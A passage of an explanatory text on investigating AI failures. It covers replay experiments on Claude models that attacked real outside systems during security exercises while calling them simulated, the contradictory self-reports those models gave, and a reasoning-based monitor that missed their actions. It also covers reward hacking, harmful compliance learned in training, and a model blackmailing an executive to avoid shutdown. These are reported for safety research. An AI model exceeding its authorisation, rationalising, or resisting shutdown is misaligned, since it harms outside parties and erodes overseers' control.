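A small share of requests can affect many users. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of this, a user would have a 30% chance of being affected after about 45 messages. But the chance rose at the end of August, and the system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. Some people therefore had a much worse experience than others, which made the complaints look contradictory.

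Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer may still pass. The test results were noisy, and the bugs had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed requests greatly increased the number that were misdirected. Complaints jumped that day, but nobody immediately connected them with the change.

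Random variation in test scores alone could have hidden the first bug. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 500 test questions correctly, and a misdirected request is 50 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. With 0.8% of requests affected, the expected score falls by 0.4 points, but chance typically moves it by about 1.8 points. With 16% affected, the score would fall by 8 points. That drop is easy to see, but only if someone runs the test on the affected servers while the bug is active. Anthropic has since decided to run such tests continuously on its live systems.

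The compiler fault was a typical Heisenbug. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the result depended on whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. They reduced the fault to a short piece of code that gave wrong results on the TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. This was a clean counterfactual test of the hardware and its compiler, and it didn't require understanding anything inside Claude. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there too as a precaution.

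### A difference of degree?

Large written systems were arguably already black boxes, and learned components only make an old problem somewhat worse. The earlier cases partly support this, since the investigators of Qantas Flight 72 never found what triggered the false data. Experiments on a network can even be easier, because its owner can copy it, run it a million times on one input and record every intermediate number, which nobody could do with Jean Bookout's Camry.

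Diagnosing learned software differs from diagnosing written software once the search has narrowed. After the 2003 blackout, engineers could say exactly what was wrong with the alarm program, and CrowdStrike could search its other rule types for the same mismatch. If Cruise's engineers had collected every image in which their software lost track of someone, they would have had many examples of the mistake but still not known what the network had learned wrongly. They could have trained it on more such images and checked whether it lost track of fewer people. But further training can change how a network handles everything else, so they would have had to retest that too.

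Failures in written software don't always have a neat explanation either. Many repairs only add missing code, and the Mars Polar Lander's software followed its requirements. Still, an engineer can usually state the missing condition and check that the new code contains it. The objection therefore seems right about finding the responsible component, because the old experiments still work nearly as well. It is much weaker about explaining and repairing a fault inside a network, because investigators need evidence of what the model was responding to and what in its training led to that response.

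## Experiments on a recorded AI failure

When an AI agent does something wrong, investigators often have its transcript, which contains what the model read, what it did, and the reasoning it wrote before each action. If they also have the model, they can restart it from any point in the transcript, change one thing, and see whether it acts differently.

Anthropic ran such experiments for an assessment published in September 2026, after Claude models in security exercises had acted against real outside systems. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Of the three models Anthropic studied closely, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model kept describing the outside systems as simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but took it to be part of the exercise.

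In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have acted as they did because they believed their targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this account on what the models had written. Investigators can test it by changing the belief, which should change the actions if the belief caused them.

### Four kinds of evidence

Investigators usually start with the model's written reasoning because it is quick to read and often states a motive. But models don't write down everything that influences them, and what they write may justify something they were going to do anyway. The reasoning can also persuade a reader that the actions were acceptable. Anthropic has an automated monitor, itself a language model, that scans transcripts for sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when given the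 full Mythos 5 transcript, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only messages, actions and results.

Investigators can also question the model. They cut the transcript at some point, insert a question as if a person had interrupted the run, and collect many answers. The method's weakness is that the answers depend on how the question is worded. Mythos 5's answers to one question acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. In 75% of Opus 4.7's answers, the model was described as authorised to access its target. When the question was who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's system, every answer conceded that the model had none. The second question may have drawn out information the model already had, or it may have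 suggested the answer.

In resampling, investigators edit the transcript, restart the model from that point many times, and count how often it takes the action in question. This applies the counterfactual test to what the model reads, and it doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. But an edit may produce a situation that would never occur in practice. The rest of the transcript also stays in place, and any earlier misbehaviour in it may encourage more. When Anthropic ran continuations of several steps, it also had another Claude model make up the outside systems' responses.

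Finally, investigators can examine activations, the intermediate numbers that a network calculates as it reads and writes. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a paragraph of description, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 points in the run. At 44 of these points (19%), the autoencoder's description included a statement that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text contained no such statement. The template lens found slightly more signs of words such as "perhaps" in these passages than in comparable text (11.6% of positions compared with 8.2%).

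However, the autoencoder can produce false details, and the lens gives only scores for single words, so Anthropic treats both results as weak evidence. Neither tool changes anything inside the model, so even a genuine sign of doubt would not show that the doubt had affected what the model did.

Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is reasonable for finding out what a model says about its situation, but seems less so for finding out what caused an action. Both methods assume that the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly, which was the point in dispute. Anthropic also has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, which resampling provides. Language models classified most of the outputs, and a classifier that is too strict or too lenient will distort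 a single percentage more than the difference between two percentages.

### Signs of a real network

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing fresh copies of the model the results that the original had received during the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had treated about 1% as signs of the real internet and 72% as part of the simulation. It had not addressed whether the remaining 27% were real or simulated.

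The model was the same in both cases, so inability to recognise the evidence can't explain the gap. Something in the context of the run must have caused it, but the contrast doesn't identify what, because the fresh copies lacked all of the run's history, including the statement that there was no internet access. A model that trusted this statement had some reason to read an ambiguous result as simulated. Anthropic also asked the copies directly, whereas during the run the model had to raise the question itself. This difference explains little of the gap, since leaving out the 27% raises the 1% to less than 2%.

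The research model showed a smaller gap. During a long stretch in which it tested whether the internet was real, it counted 31% of the evidence as real, while a fresh copy counted 66%. The model concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of Anthropic's replays of that stretch, so the original mistake was not a fluke.

Questions inserted throughout the Mythos 5 transcript show how the model's stated view changed. Shortly after committing to its harmful plan, the model acknowledged in up to about 88% of answers that it might be affecting real systems. About 180 actions later, the figure had fallen to 15%, and it was near zero when the model carried out the plan. It rose to about 40% after the system condensed the transcript to save space, so the stated view probably depended on how the history was presented as well as on the evidence.

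### Changing the belief

To test the July account directly, Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from two points, one where it was still exploring and one where it was about to commit to the plan. Anthropic edited the most recent results to point more clearly to either a real network or a simulated one. At the second point, evidence of a real network increased the share of runs whose reasoning included the possibility that the target was real, from about 11% to 88%. The share in which the model then acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

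The July account predicted the actions would change too. The edit clearly changed the model's stated view, so the model can't simply have overlooked the edit. Thinking the target might be real was evidently not enough to stop the model.

When Anthropic added a line stating that the system was a live host on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The July account was therefore partly right. The model mostly held back when it had been told that a system was real, but went ahead when it only had good reason to think so.

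Anthropic also found reasons to doubt that the stated belief was sincere. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. The two answers contradict each other, so at least one can't be an honest report of a belief. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7% of cases. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The company concluded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even if that could cause harm.

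### A reminder that wears off

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 carried on mainly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how far back in the transcript the message appeared.

| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
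| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was the same each time, so its content can't explain the decline. All the figures are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 replays per row. If so, the differences between 55%, 45% and 40% could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 90% to 40% is very unlikely to be.

Anthropic's explanation is that a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. But a reminder three turns back is older and has more text after it, which might also weaken it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a control that could separate the two explanations by replacing part of the history with harmless material of the same length. If the reminder still worked after three turns of filler, the model's own activity would be the more likely cause.

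### Real, but authorised?

The same kind of experiment produced a different result for Opus 4.7. Anthropic replayed the part of the model's run where it dealt with a real company's system, with several changes to the transcript.

| Added to the transcript | Any contact with the target | Contact that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
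| A notice from the target that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the user prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The contrast shows that authorisation was what mattered for this model. Evidence that the company was real made no clear difference, as with Mythos 5, but for a different reason. Opus 4.7 already said in 89% of answers that the company was real, so the registration record could hardly raise that figure. The user's message may have worked better than the notice because of who sent it or because it was more forceful, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

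Although Opus 4.7 responded to information about authorisation, it rarely looked for any. Its reasoning included questions about who owned the system or whether the model had permission in only 1.5% of replays. The original instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. Naming them would probably have prevented the harm, so this omission was also a root cause.

### Was it luck, the exercise or the model?

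The research model stopped by itself after it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs, although the original transcript alone makes stopping look like good judgement. If each further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would have needed about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely.

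Replacing the company's name with a fictional one reduced the rate of stopping from 5.5% to zero, so the model did respond to the name, though seldom strongly enough to stop. Anthropic also wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning. The model always stopped after a statement that the situation was real, never stopped after a statement that it was simulated, and stopped 14% of the time after a neutral opening. The difference between 14% and 5.5% may be chance, but inserted text may also have some effect regardless of its content, so such experiments need a neutral version for comparison.

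In another edit, Anthropic added an instruction that the research model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model then gave up within four turns in every run that started from the point where its assigned target had stopped working. It gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs that started from a later point, after it had debated whether the internet was real. The lack of permission to stop was therefore another cause that someone could have removed, and removing it worked better from the earlier point.

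Investigators can also replay the same transcript with a different model. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, the lowest rate of the nine Claude models tested. Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 always declined. All of them read the same history, so the badly configured exercise can't fully explain the failure. The comparison is not quite fair, because only Mythos 5 was continuing its own work.

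Anthropic therefore also had the models attempt simulated exercises from the start. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. However, a model that called its surroundings simulated in these exercises was correct. Resampling also can't show what in Mythos 5's training made it worse.

### Telling an origin from a knock-on effect

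Anthropic's investigators chose most of their test points after reading the transcripts, one of which had 1,881 actions. Researchers have tried to automate the search for the decisive step, usually defined as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) gives an example of why this is hard. An assistant checks a $45,000 invoice against a written procedure that requires a procurement office review only above $50,000. The company has lowered the limit to $25,000 without updating the procedure. The assistant then ignores two database fields, one showing that this supplier needs a review and another showing that approval is pending, and looks up the supplier's contract instead of the current policy. No tool reports an error. Each of these steps looks like a mistake when read alone, but the assistant was only following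 the outdated procedure.

Who&When, a 2025 dataset, contains 184 failed runs, in each of which experts marked one decisive step. In the first tests, language models read the transcripts and tried to find that step. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but no method found the exact step more than about 14% of the time, as Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay*.

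Later methods do better. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the steps after an error often look worse than the error itself, because they contain failed attempts to recover from it. The paper's method scores each step using a separate language model's internal representation of it, then passes part of that score back to the earlier steps that the step seems to depend on. It found the marked step in 47.6% of the runs by automatically generated agent teams and 34.5% of those by hand-built ones.

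The decisive step is harder to find in longer runs. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs in which that step typically came 48 steps before the end. Their method found it in 24.1% of cases, compared with 13.2% for the best existing method they tested.

The method of Zhao and colleagues was right in 72.7% of 60 synthetic runs. The faults were planted, and the assistant's reasoning often named the document it was following, which probably made these runs easier than real ones. On ten of the more complex runs, the method found the origin four times when the model saw the whole transcript at once and twice when it judged each step separately. That difference is too small to prove much, but it fits the invoice example, where nobody could recognise the later steps as consequences without seeing the procedure.

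A failed run may not always have a single correct failure step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts annotate 289 runs and found that they differed on the failure step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the problem with code. The paper concludes that low scores on datasets with a single answer reflect the datasets more than the models. This seems to explain some of the errors. But a step that several experts agree on could still be a symptom rather than the cause, because they too are only reading the transcript.

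### Restarting from every step

One experiment is to restart the agent just before a suspect step and see whether the run succeeds. Shah warns that this also gives the agent another chance at every later step. Suppose the real mistake is at step 5, and the agent makes it half the time. Half the restarts from just before step 2 would then succeed, even though step 2 was harmless. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a restart still makes a measurable difference.

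Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each does so independently 30% of the time. Redrawing either step alone lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, so each seems to account for 70 percentage points. But redrawing both lowers it only to 9%, a total of 91 points and not 140. Shah therefore uses the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect with the other one fixed and with the other one redrawn:

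½ · [(1 − 0.3) + (0.3 − 0.09)] = 0.455

Each step gets half of the 91 points. Shah's program came close to this even split, with 0.44 and 0.45, though only in an artificial model with a known answer.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied restarts to 47 failed runs of a coding agent. They estimated the agent's chance of success after various steps by restarting it many times, then looked for the largest drop:

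V(t) = chance of success when the agent continues after step t

drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In one run, the chance fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, when the agent searched for a file and turned to the wrong part of the program. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit.

Four language models also read the transcripts and named the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers matched the step with the largest drop in the agent's chance of success. That comparison is a little harsh, because the restart method itself found the exact step in only 28% of simulated repetitions. More importantly, the restarts showed no drop at 66% of the steps the models named, although 16 or more restarts on each side could have missed a small one. The two newest models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

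In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so it makes little sense to look for one decisive step in them. Shen and colleagues could still identify when starting over had become better than continuing. By their estimate, restarting at that point would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a language model had named would lower it by 3 to 8 points. The measurements took an average of 331 restarts per run, and about a quarter of the runs they tried could not be replayed accurately enough to use.

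Inaccurate replay can also go unnoticed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and restored several copies of each. The copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. But the copies always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only them would have thought the replay was exact. The differences disappeared once the saved states included the position in the sequence of random numbers. The final results were the same in every case, and a fixed rule stood in for the AI model, so it is unclear how much such differences matter in practice. Anthropic's single-action replays largely avoid the problem, because the model chooses its next action from the transcript alone.

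Researchers can also plant the error themselves, so that they know where it is. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it includes only cases in which the error turned success into failure. Each failure therefore began at a known point, but planted errors may be as unrealistic as many faults injected into ordinary code. A collection built this way also leaves out failures that develop gradually, which were the majority in the runs that Shen and colleagues measured.

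## Tracing a learned behaviour back to training

Replaying a transcript can show what led a model to act as it did on one occasion, but not why training produced a model that would act that way. To explain that, investigators have to find which parts of the training were responsible. Training data attribution is the attempt to trace a behaviour to individual training examples.

A large language model first learns to predict text (pretraining). Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers usually train it to imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and on scores given to its own answers (reinforcement learning). An unwanted behaviour can start in any of these stages, and later stages may fail to correct it.

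### The ideal test and the usual estimate

Ideally, an investigator would apply the counterfactual test to training by removing the suspect data, training again from the same starting point, and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. This is expensive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) needed about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip to train each of their models, which are small by current standards. At $2.50 an hour, each test would cost $50,000, far too much to repeat for each of millions of documents. Removing one document may also change nothing because another has the same effect, just as fixing one of two faults that can each cause a failure does not prevent it.

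Researchers therefore estimate what retraining would show. Statisticians developed influence functions for this in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017. The influence of a training example z on a behaviour B is:

influence(z) = −∇B(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ)

- θ stands for the model's weights after training.
- B(θ) is the behaviour expressed as a number, such as the probability of a certain word. ∇B(θ) lists how much B would change if each weight were slightly larger.
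- ℓ(z, θ) is the model's loss on the example, and ∇ℓ(z, θ) lists how that loss would change with each weight.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss rises when the weights move away from their current values. In effect, it measures how firmly the whole of the data holds each weight in place.

The minus sign is there because training moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. A positive result means that giving the example slightly more weight in training would strengthen the behaviour, so removing it should weaken the behaviour by about the same amount.

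Suppose the furnace controller's learned component is a single number θ, the temperature at which it switches the heater off. The training data are three records of a skilled operator switching it off, at 890, 900 and 940 degrees, and the loss for each record z is ½(θ − z)². Training sets θ to the average, 910. To find the 940 record's influence on the switching temperature, we set B = θ, so ∇B is 1. Each record contributes 1 to the Hessian, so H is 3. The gradient of the loss for the 940 record is 910 − 940 = −30.

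influence = −1 · (1/3) · (−30) = 10

The formula predicts that removing the record would lower the switching temperature by 10 degrees, to 900. Retraining on the other two records gives 895, a drop of 15. The formula underestimates the drop because it assumes a tiny change to the data, and removing this record took out a third of it. With 1,000 records, the estimated drop would be within about 0.1% of the correct value.

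For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 billion billion entries, so nobody calculates it in full. Some methods approximate it. Others leave it out and check only whether the example's gradient points in a direction that strengthens the behaviour, which can change how examples rank by influence. Suppose a behaviour depends equally on two weights, and the data hold the first a hundred times more firmly than the second. Example X pushes the first weight with a force of 10, and example Y pushes the second with a force of 2, so X looks five times as influential as Y if the Hessian is left out. Including the Hessian divides each push by how firmly the weight is held. X then scores 10/100 = 0.1 and Y scores 2/1 = 2, which makes Y twenty times as influential as X.

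Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, set out what the main methods assume.

| Method | Change to the example | How the model responds |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Removal | Full retraining |
| Influence function | Very slightly more weight | The weights settle at a new optimum nearby |
| Trajectory methods, such as TracIn | More weight | Effects at several saved stages of training add up |
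| Gradient similarity | More weight | A single training step |

Activation methods need even less computation. They compare the model's internal activations on each training example with its activations when it shows the behaviour, and rank the examples by similarity. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal and colleagues, 2026), activation methods filtered harmful examples about as well as the methods they were compared with, using less than a tenth of the computation.

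### The goblins

OpenAI's best-known inquiry of this kind concerned ChatGPT's use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the two words a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit after it grew worse with GPT-5.4.

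1. OpenAI looked at where the word appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.
2. The company compared answers that the model had given to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with the creature words and some without. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.
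3. OpenAI then tracked the words over the course of training. They became more common with the Nerdy prompt and, by nearly the same proportion, without it, although the reward applied only with the prompt.
4. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

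Goblins were mentioned about 78 times as often in responses with the Nerdy prompt as in others, so a general fashion for the word was an unlikely explanation. But a third of the mentions came from responses without that prompt, so it could not be the whole cause.

All four links are correlations. The second comes closest to an experiment because it holds the task fixed, but answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have reflected that. A better test would be to replace "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and score it again. The third link has a similar weakness, since anything else in training that encouraged whimsical language could have raised both rates.

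The fix tested only part of the explanation. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell. Because that personality had produced two-thirds of them, a drop was almost bound to happen and is not evidence of how the model learned the habit. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the data. Because it made both changes together, we could not tell which one mattered even if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, and OpenAI's account includes no results from a model trained that way. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, which fits the idea that the habit had spread through training. For its coding tool Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures.

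The explanation is still probably right, because it accounts for several odd facts that have no other obvious connection. An experiment by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, also makes it more plausible. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) added mentions of goblins to 5% of a model's fine-tuning examples and to new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, including on unrelated topics. So a small share of the data could have caused a habit like the one OpenAI saw, although the experiment used examples rather than a reward signal.

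### Changing the data and training again

Researchers can do the retraining that OpenAI's account lacks when the data are public and the training stage is short. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies habits that arise because developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each with its own purpose and accidental patterns. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something in the question had triggered a habit of contradicting people.

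Anthropic's data are private, so the team traced such habits in Tülu 3, a model whose training data the research institute Ai2 has published. Their tool, TURF, starts from a bad answer, finds the 1,000 training answers that most resemble it in the relevant respect, and then counts the features their questions share. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code nobody had asked for, and TURF linked this to formal vocabulary in the question. For example, "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single set of coding problems.

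That result shows an association, but the team tested the cause of another habit. Tülu 3 generated a response denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data contained about 250 examples that correctly reject false claims of the same form, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. Murray and colleagues trained a series of models with different numbers of these examples. Removing them, or adding examples that confirm true inventions, reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The cause was therefore an imbalance between the two kinds of examples, which developers could correct by changing the number of either kind. However, the retraining covered only supervised fine-tuning, and later reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken such habits.

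In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri investigated a more serious problem that nobody had planted. After preference training, Ai2's model OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had refused before, but only if they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. They took 150 such requests and averaged the difference in activations between the new, compliant answers and the old refusals. They then ranked training pairs by how closely the difference between the better and worse answers matched that average. In the top-ranked pairs, the answer labelled as better complied with an offensive request and the other refused.

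They changed the data in three ways and repeated the preference training each time.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap "better" and "worse" in those pairs | 78% |
| Leave out data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

The first result shows that the removed pairs were responsible for much of the behaviour. Swapped pairs actively train the model to refuse, so the second result doesn't show that swapping revealed more of the cause. Ranking the data by activations cost about $30, against $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that judged each pair. The two more expensive methods did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed many.

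Researchers can also predict a habit before training. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes doing this for Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used for its Olmo models. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model later learned. This is a demanding test, because predictions made before training can't be adjusted to fit the result. The method flagged pairs that reward complying with harmful requests framed as fiction, and correcting for them restored the refusals while keeping the general improvement. It also predicted that training would encourage stories in which characters kill fish by passing gas in a pond, a habit few people would think to test for.

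The trained model also invented more web links and flattered people who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. Goodfire could reduce these behaviours but not eliminate them. Goodfire sells these tools, so it has an interest in the results, but others can check them using the data, intermediate models and training recipes that Ai2 (2026) has published.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used attribution in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* to find training pairs that mainly affected something other than their intended target. Retraining without those pairs improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points, but the study covered only 200 pairs.

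### When an attribution score misleads

Without retraining, it is hard to tell whether an attribution method has found the right data. As *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out, nobody knows which real training data caused a behaviour, so researchers usually plant a cause and check whether the method finds it.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) traces a learned behaviour back to training in reinforcement learning, where the training data are the model's own attempts. A small model learned to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A few examples started the habit, and a bonus for some of the attempts containing "QZXBT" reinforced it early in training. A closely matched earlier experiment showed that the rewarded attempts helped cause the habit. Retraining without them made it 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of random attempts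 had no effect.

Standard gradient methods picked out the rewarded attempts four to five times as often as chance. But Nautiyal also ranked attempts by the size of their gradient alone, ignoring the behaviour, and this did as well or better in two of three training runs. The model makes several attempts at each task and learns only if their scores differ. The bonus created such differences, so a large gradient identified the attempts the model was learning from. Among those attempts, every method did little better than guessing.

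Results for individual attempts were unstable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, one method scored 0.62 in one trial and 0.53 when Nautiyal repeated it with fresh attempts from the same model. The habit itself also varied, appearing in 100%, 40% and 70% of test questions after three training runs with identical settings. The experiment used one small model and one planted word, and methods that examine single words instead of whole answers looked more promising. Still, the results suggest that tracing a behaviour to reinforcement learning from a single run may be unreliable.

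Two methods can also rank training examples differently even when both are correct. Li and colleagues used an image classifier simple enough to calculate influences exactly, and found that the ranking could change with the measure of behaviour, the change to the training example, and the assumption about how the model responds. The ranking for a single training step had almost nothing in common with the one that uses the Hessian. For the goblins, the examples that make the word more likely may differ from the examples that could be deleted to get rid of it. An investigator has to choose which of these to look for before comparing scores, and for a repair it is usually the examples to delete.

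### Anthropic's search for the origin of biased reasoning

After concluding that Claude Mythos 5 had argued away evidence that its targets were real, Anthropic searched the model's training for the origin of this biased reasoning. It wrote 12 scenarios that give a model an incentive to explain away a rule or an inconvenient fact, and had another model score how severe the biased reasoning was, from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Its successor Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each averaged less than 2.

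The goblins became more common as training went on, but biased reasoning did not, which suggests that reinforcement learning had not rewarded it. A classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late. In the most common form, the model reasoned that it could break a rule because the tests would not check for it. Anthropic also looked for episodes in which the model excused reckless or dishonest actions because its surroundings were simulated. On certain computer and website tasks, these fell from 0.65% to 0.14%, although the late figure was still higher than for most of the other models.

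These trends are evidence against training having rewarded the behaviour directly, but training could still have caused it indirectly. The surroundings in those tasks were simulated, and Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulations may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Habits learned in one kind of task can also carry over to others. Anthropic had trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored, and that variant attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while no released Claude model did so. This shows that flawed training tasks can lead to such behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5.

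The clearest result came from an experiment in which Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with more alignment environments. These are practice tasks that reward the model for respecting a limit, for example by accepting that a task is impossible.

| Model | Average severity |
|---|---|
| The copy from midway through training | 5.2 |
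| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |
| The copy after training with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early environments of this kind and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving the environments out was a mistake. This omission comes close to being a root cause, because someone could have done something about it.

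The experiment used a broader set of environments than Anthropic had at the time, so it can't show how much the early ones would have helped. It also doesn't explain why the model scored 5.2 in the first place. The severity score may leave out something important, since the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 but took severely harmful actions only about a quarter as often in the simulated exercises. Anthropic concluded that it had found no single root cause and did not fully understand why Mythos 5 was so much worse than its other models.

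### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In an experiment in 2025, Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic did not know at first where this behaviour came from. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

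- The training meant to make Claude well behaved had accidentally rewarded such actions.
- Claude had picked up a bad habit while training on other skills.
- Safety training had not covered situations like this one, so Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave.

They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training at the time consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, adds that the company ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model. Misbehaviour in scenarios of this kind fell slightly and then levelled off, so post-training did not seem to be creating it. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, perhaps because part of its good conduct was tied to the character called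 Claude. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

The evidence that post-training didn't cause the behaviour is fairly good. The evidence that it came from pretraining is weaker, because uplifting stories might reduce blackmail wherever it came from. A simple gap in coverage also doesn't easily explain one result. When Kutasov and colleagues added about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar situations, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also included the model's ethical reasons, so the training had apparently lacked the right kind of answer as well as the right situations.

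The direct test is to pretrain a model without the suspect text. Tice and colleagues did this with models with 6.9 billion weights. Before any post-training, they asked each model to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action for an AI to take.

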